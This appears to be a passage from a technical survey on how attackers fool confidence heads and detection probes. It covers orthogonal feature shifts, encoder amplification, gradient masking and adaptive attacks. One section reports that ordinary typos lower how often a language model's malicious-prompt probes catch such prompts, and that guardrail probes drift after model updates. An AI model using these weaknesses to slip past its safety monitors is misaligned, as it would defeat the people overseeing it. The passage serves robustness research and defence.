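Part of a head's sensitivity lies in directions that have no effect on the classifier. Suppose the class layer computes each score as $a_k = v_k\cdot z + c_k$. Split the linear head's weights into two parts, $w = w_\parallel + w_\perp$, where $w_\parallel$ is a combination of the class weights $v_k$, and $w_\perp$ is at right angles to all of them. Now move the features by

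$$\Delta = -r\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

Since $v_k\cdot\Delta = 0$ for every class $k$, the class scores, softmax confidence and predicted label don't change, but the head's raw output falls by $r\,\|w_\perp\|$. If $\|w\| = 2$ and $\|w_\perp\| = 1.6$, a move of length $r = 0.5$ lowers the raw output by 0.8 and the head's confidence from 0.88 to 0.77.

With ten classes and 512 features, many dimensions are available for $w_\perp$, but with 1,000 classes there may be none. The same argument applies to a more complex head over short distances, with the gradient of its output in place of $w$.

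A designer could remove this weakness by forcing $w_\perp$ to zero, but a linear head could then use only the information in the class scores. *ATRO* (2020) argues for keeping the freedom to use more than these scores, because a separately learned rejection rule can reject inputs that no threshold on the classifier's confidence could.

A confidence head that is free to learn a complex rule does not necessarily learn a good one. When Pang and colleagues tested ATRO under attack at 8/255, it was 36.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted, compared with 57.3% for an adversarially trained classifier with softmax confidence. ATRO was also less accurate on clean images (73.4% compared with 86.5%), so much of the gap may come from its classifier.

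### The encoder's share

An attacker changes pixels or words, and the encoder determines how far the features move. If the encoder stretches an input change $\delta$ by a factor of at most $S$, the features move a distance $r \le S\,\|\delta\|$. On a CIFAR image, where each of the 3,072 pixel values can change by up to $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the length of $\delta$ can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74.

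Suppose an ordinary encoder has $S = 10$ and a robust one has $S = 0.3$. These are the limits on the change in a head's raw output:

| Encoder | Linear head, norm 2 | Two-layer head, norms 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $S = 10$ | 35 | 156 |
| $S = 0.3$ | 1.0 | 4.7 |

These invented numbers illustrate how the encoder can matter more than the head. A linear head on the ordinary encoder has a far larger limit than the two-layer head on the robust one.

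*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) supports this with softmax confidence. On an adversarially trained model, confidence separated adversarial examples from ordinary inputs well when the perturbations were small, but stopped working as they approached 0.03 per pixel value. Confidence did poorly on an ordinarily trained model.

In a language model, the encoder can greatly amplify a trivial change to the input. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), typos rotated a model's hidden states while hardly changing their length. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves a state of length $R$ by $2R\sin(\theta/2)$. Changing a final question mark to a slash rotated the state that the probe reads by 26.4°, which moved it by 46% of its length. For comparison, the average angle between the states of two different prompts was 34.6°.

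David and colleagues then measured how typing errors affect probes that detect malicious prompts. A mix of ordinary errors, averaging 3.3 characters per message, cut the share of malicious prompts caught by a linear probe from 97.4% to 85.4%, with false alarms held at 1%. A small network reading the same state lost 12.5 percentage points, almost the same as the linear probe's 12.0.

The probe's input made a much bigger difference. A linear probe on the average of the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points. A network that used every token lost 0.3 points, but with a typo in every second word it lost 16.8, while the original linear probe lost 6.9. Nobody had chosen these typos to fool a particular probe, so the results provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

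Head size also made little difference when the encoder changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) replaced a linear probe with a one-hidden-layer network in nine settings. After an update to the language model, the network's AUROC changed by at most 0.0079, but its false-alarm rate at the old threshold drifted. The measured drift reached a factor of two in seven settings for the network and eight for the linear probe. Resetting the threshold brought false alarms back within a factor of two of the target in all nine settings for both probes.

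The classifier's encoder also matters when the confidence head has a separate one. ConfidNet's second encoder is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the classifier's, so it probably has most of the same weaknesses.

### Gradients that mislead

There is also an argument that complex heads are safer. A linear head has the same gradient everywhere in feature space, so moving the features in one direction lowers its score for every input. A complex head's gradient varies across that space and may be hard for an attack to follow. The attack can then fail even if the head is no harder to fool.

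Suppose a head's raw output along one direction is

$$h(u) = 2 - 2u + 0.1\sin(100u)$$

The broad trend is downwards, but the ripple makes the slope $+8$ at $u = 0$. An attacker who follows this slope to lower the score will step towards negative $u$, but at $u = -0.5$ the confidence has risen from 0.88 to 0.95. A step of the same size in the other direction would have lowered it to 0.73, the same drop as without the ripple. The ripple therefore defeats a one-step attack, but not an attacker who tries both directions.

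The sigmoid can also mask gradients. Once $h$ exceeds about 17, 32-bit arithmetic stores the confidence as exactly 1 and computes its gradient as zero. An attack on the confidence then has no direction to follow, but an attack on $h$ works normally.

Some defences include a step that blocks gradients altogether. *SafetyNet* (2017) describes its detector, which reads rounded features, as hard to attack. Attacks on the detector and classifier together produced adversarial examples with low classification confidence, which a threshold could reject. But rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it gives a gradient attack little guidance. The low-confidence examples could mean that high-confidence ones are rare or that the search was poor, and a gradient attack alone can't show which.

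Attackers can get round such obstacles in several ways. Chen and colleagues used a technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, which runs the real defence to get its output but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute for the step that blocks it. They also ran an attack that targeted only the underlying classifier. An attacker can also avoid the head's gradient entirely. The softmax attack on SelectiveNet did this and slightly outperformed the direct attack on the selection head.

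An attacker can also improve the search itself. When Stutz and colleagues attacked their own defence, they kept a step only if it raised the confidence of the wrong answer and otherwise reduced the step size, a change they call crucial. They also found that starting from the unperturbed image worked well, although attacks often start from a random point. A defence that looks strong against a standard attack may therefore fail against one with better-chosen steps.

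A common check for misleading gradients is to enlarge the perturbation until the attack should always succeed. When Pang and colleagues did this for their classifier with rectified confidence, accuracy fell from 54.4% at 8/255 to 1.0% at 128/255. They measured accuracy before any rejection, so the check covers the gradients through the classifier but not those through the head. A matching test for the head would measure whether a large enough perturbation can give a wrong answer a high rectified confidence.

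### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary only the size of a confidence head and test each version against adaptive attacks. Arguments that larger heads are more or less vulnerable are therefore theoretical.

The closest test involves a different kind of head. *CIFS* (2021) uses small auxiliary classifiers inside a network to decide which features to emphasise. One version had linear classifiers at two points, and the other had a two-layer network at the earlier point. The larger version was more accurate on clean images, at 83.9% against 81.5%, but under a 100-step attack the two were almost equal, at 48.7% and 49.1%. The auxiliary classifiers predict classes, and the attack targeted the label, so these results don't show what would happen to a confidence score.

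A direct test would take little compute. It would freeze one encoder, train heads of several sizes on the same target, and attack each head's raw output with many steps and random restarts. It would also test each head on perturbations made against the others, in case the head's own gradients are a poor guide for the attack. The encoder should be adversarially trained, since an attacker may be able to move an ordinary encoder's features so far that every head fails, whatever its size.
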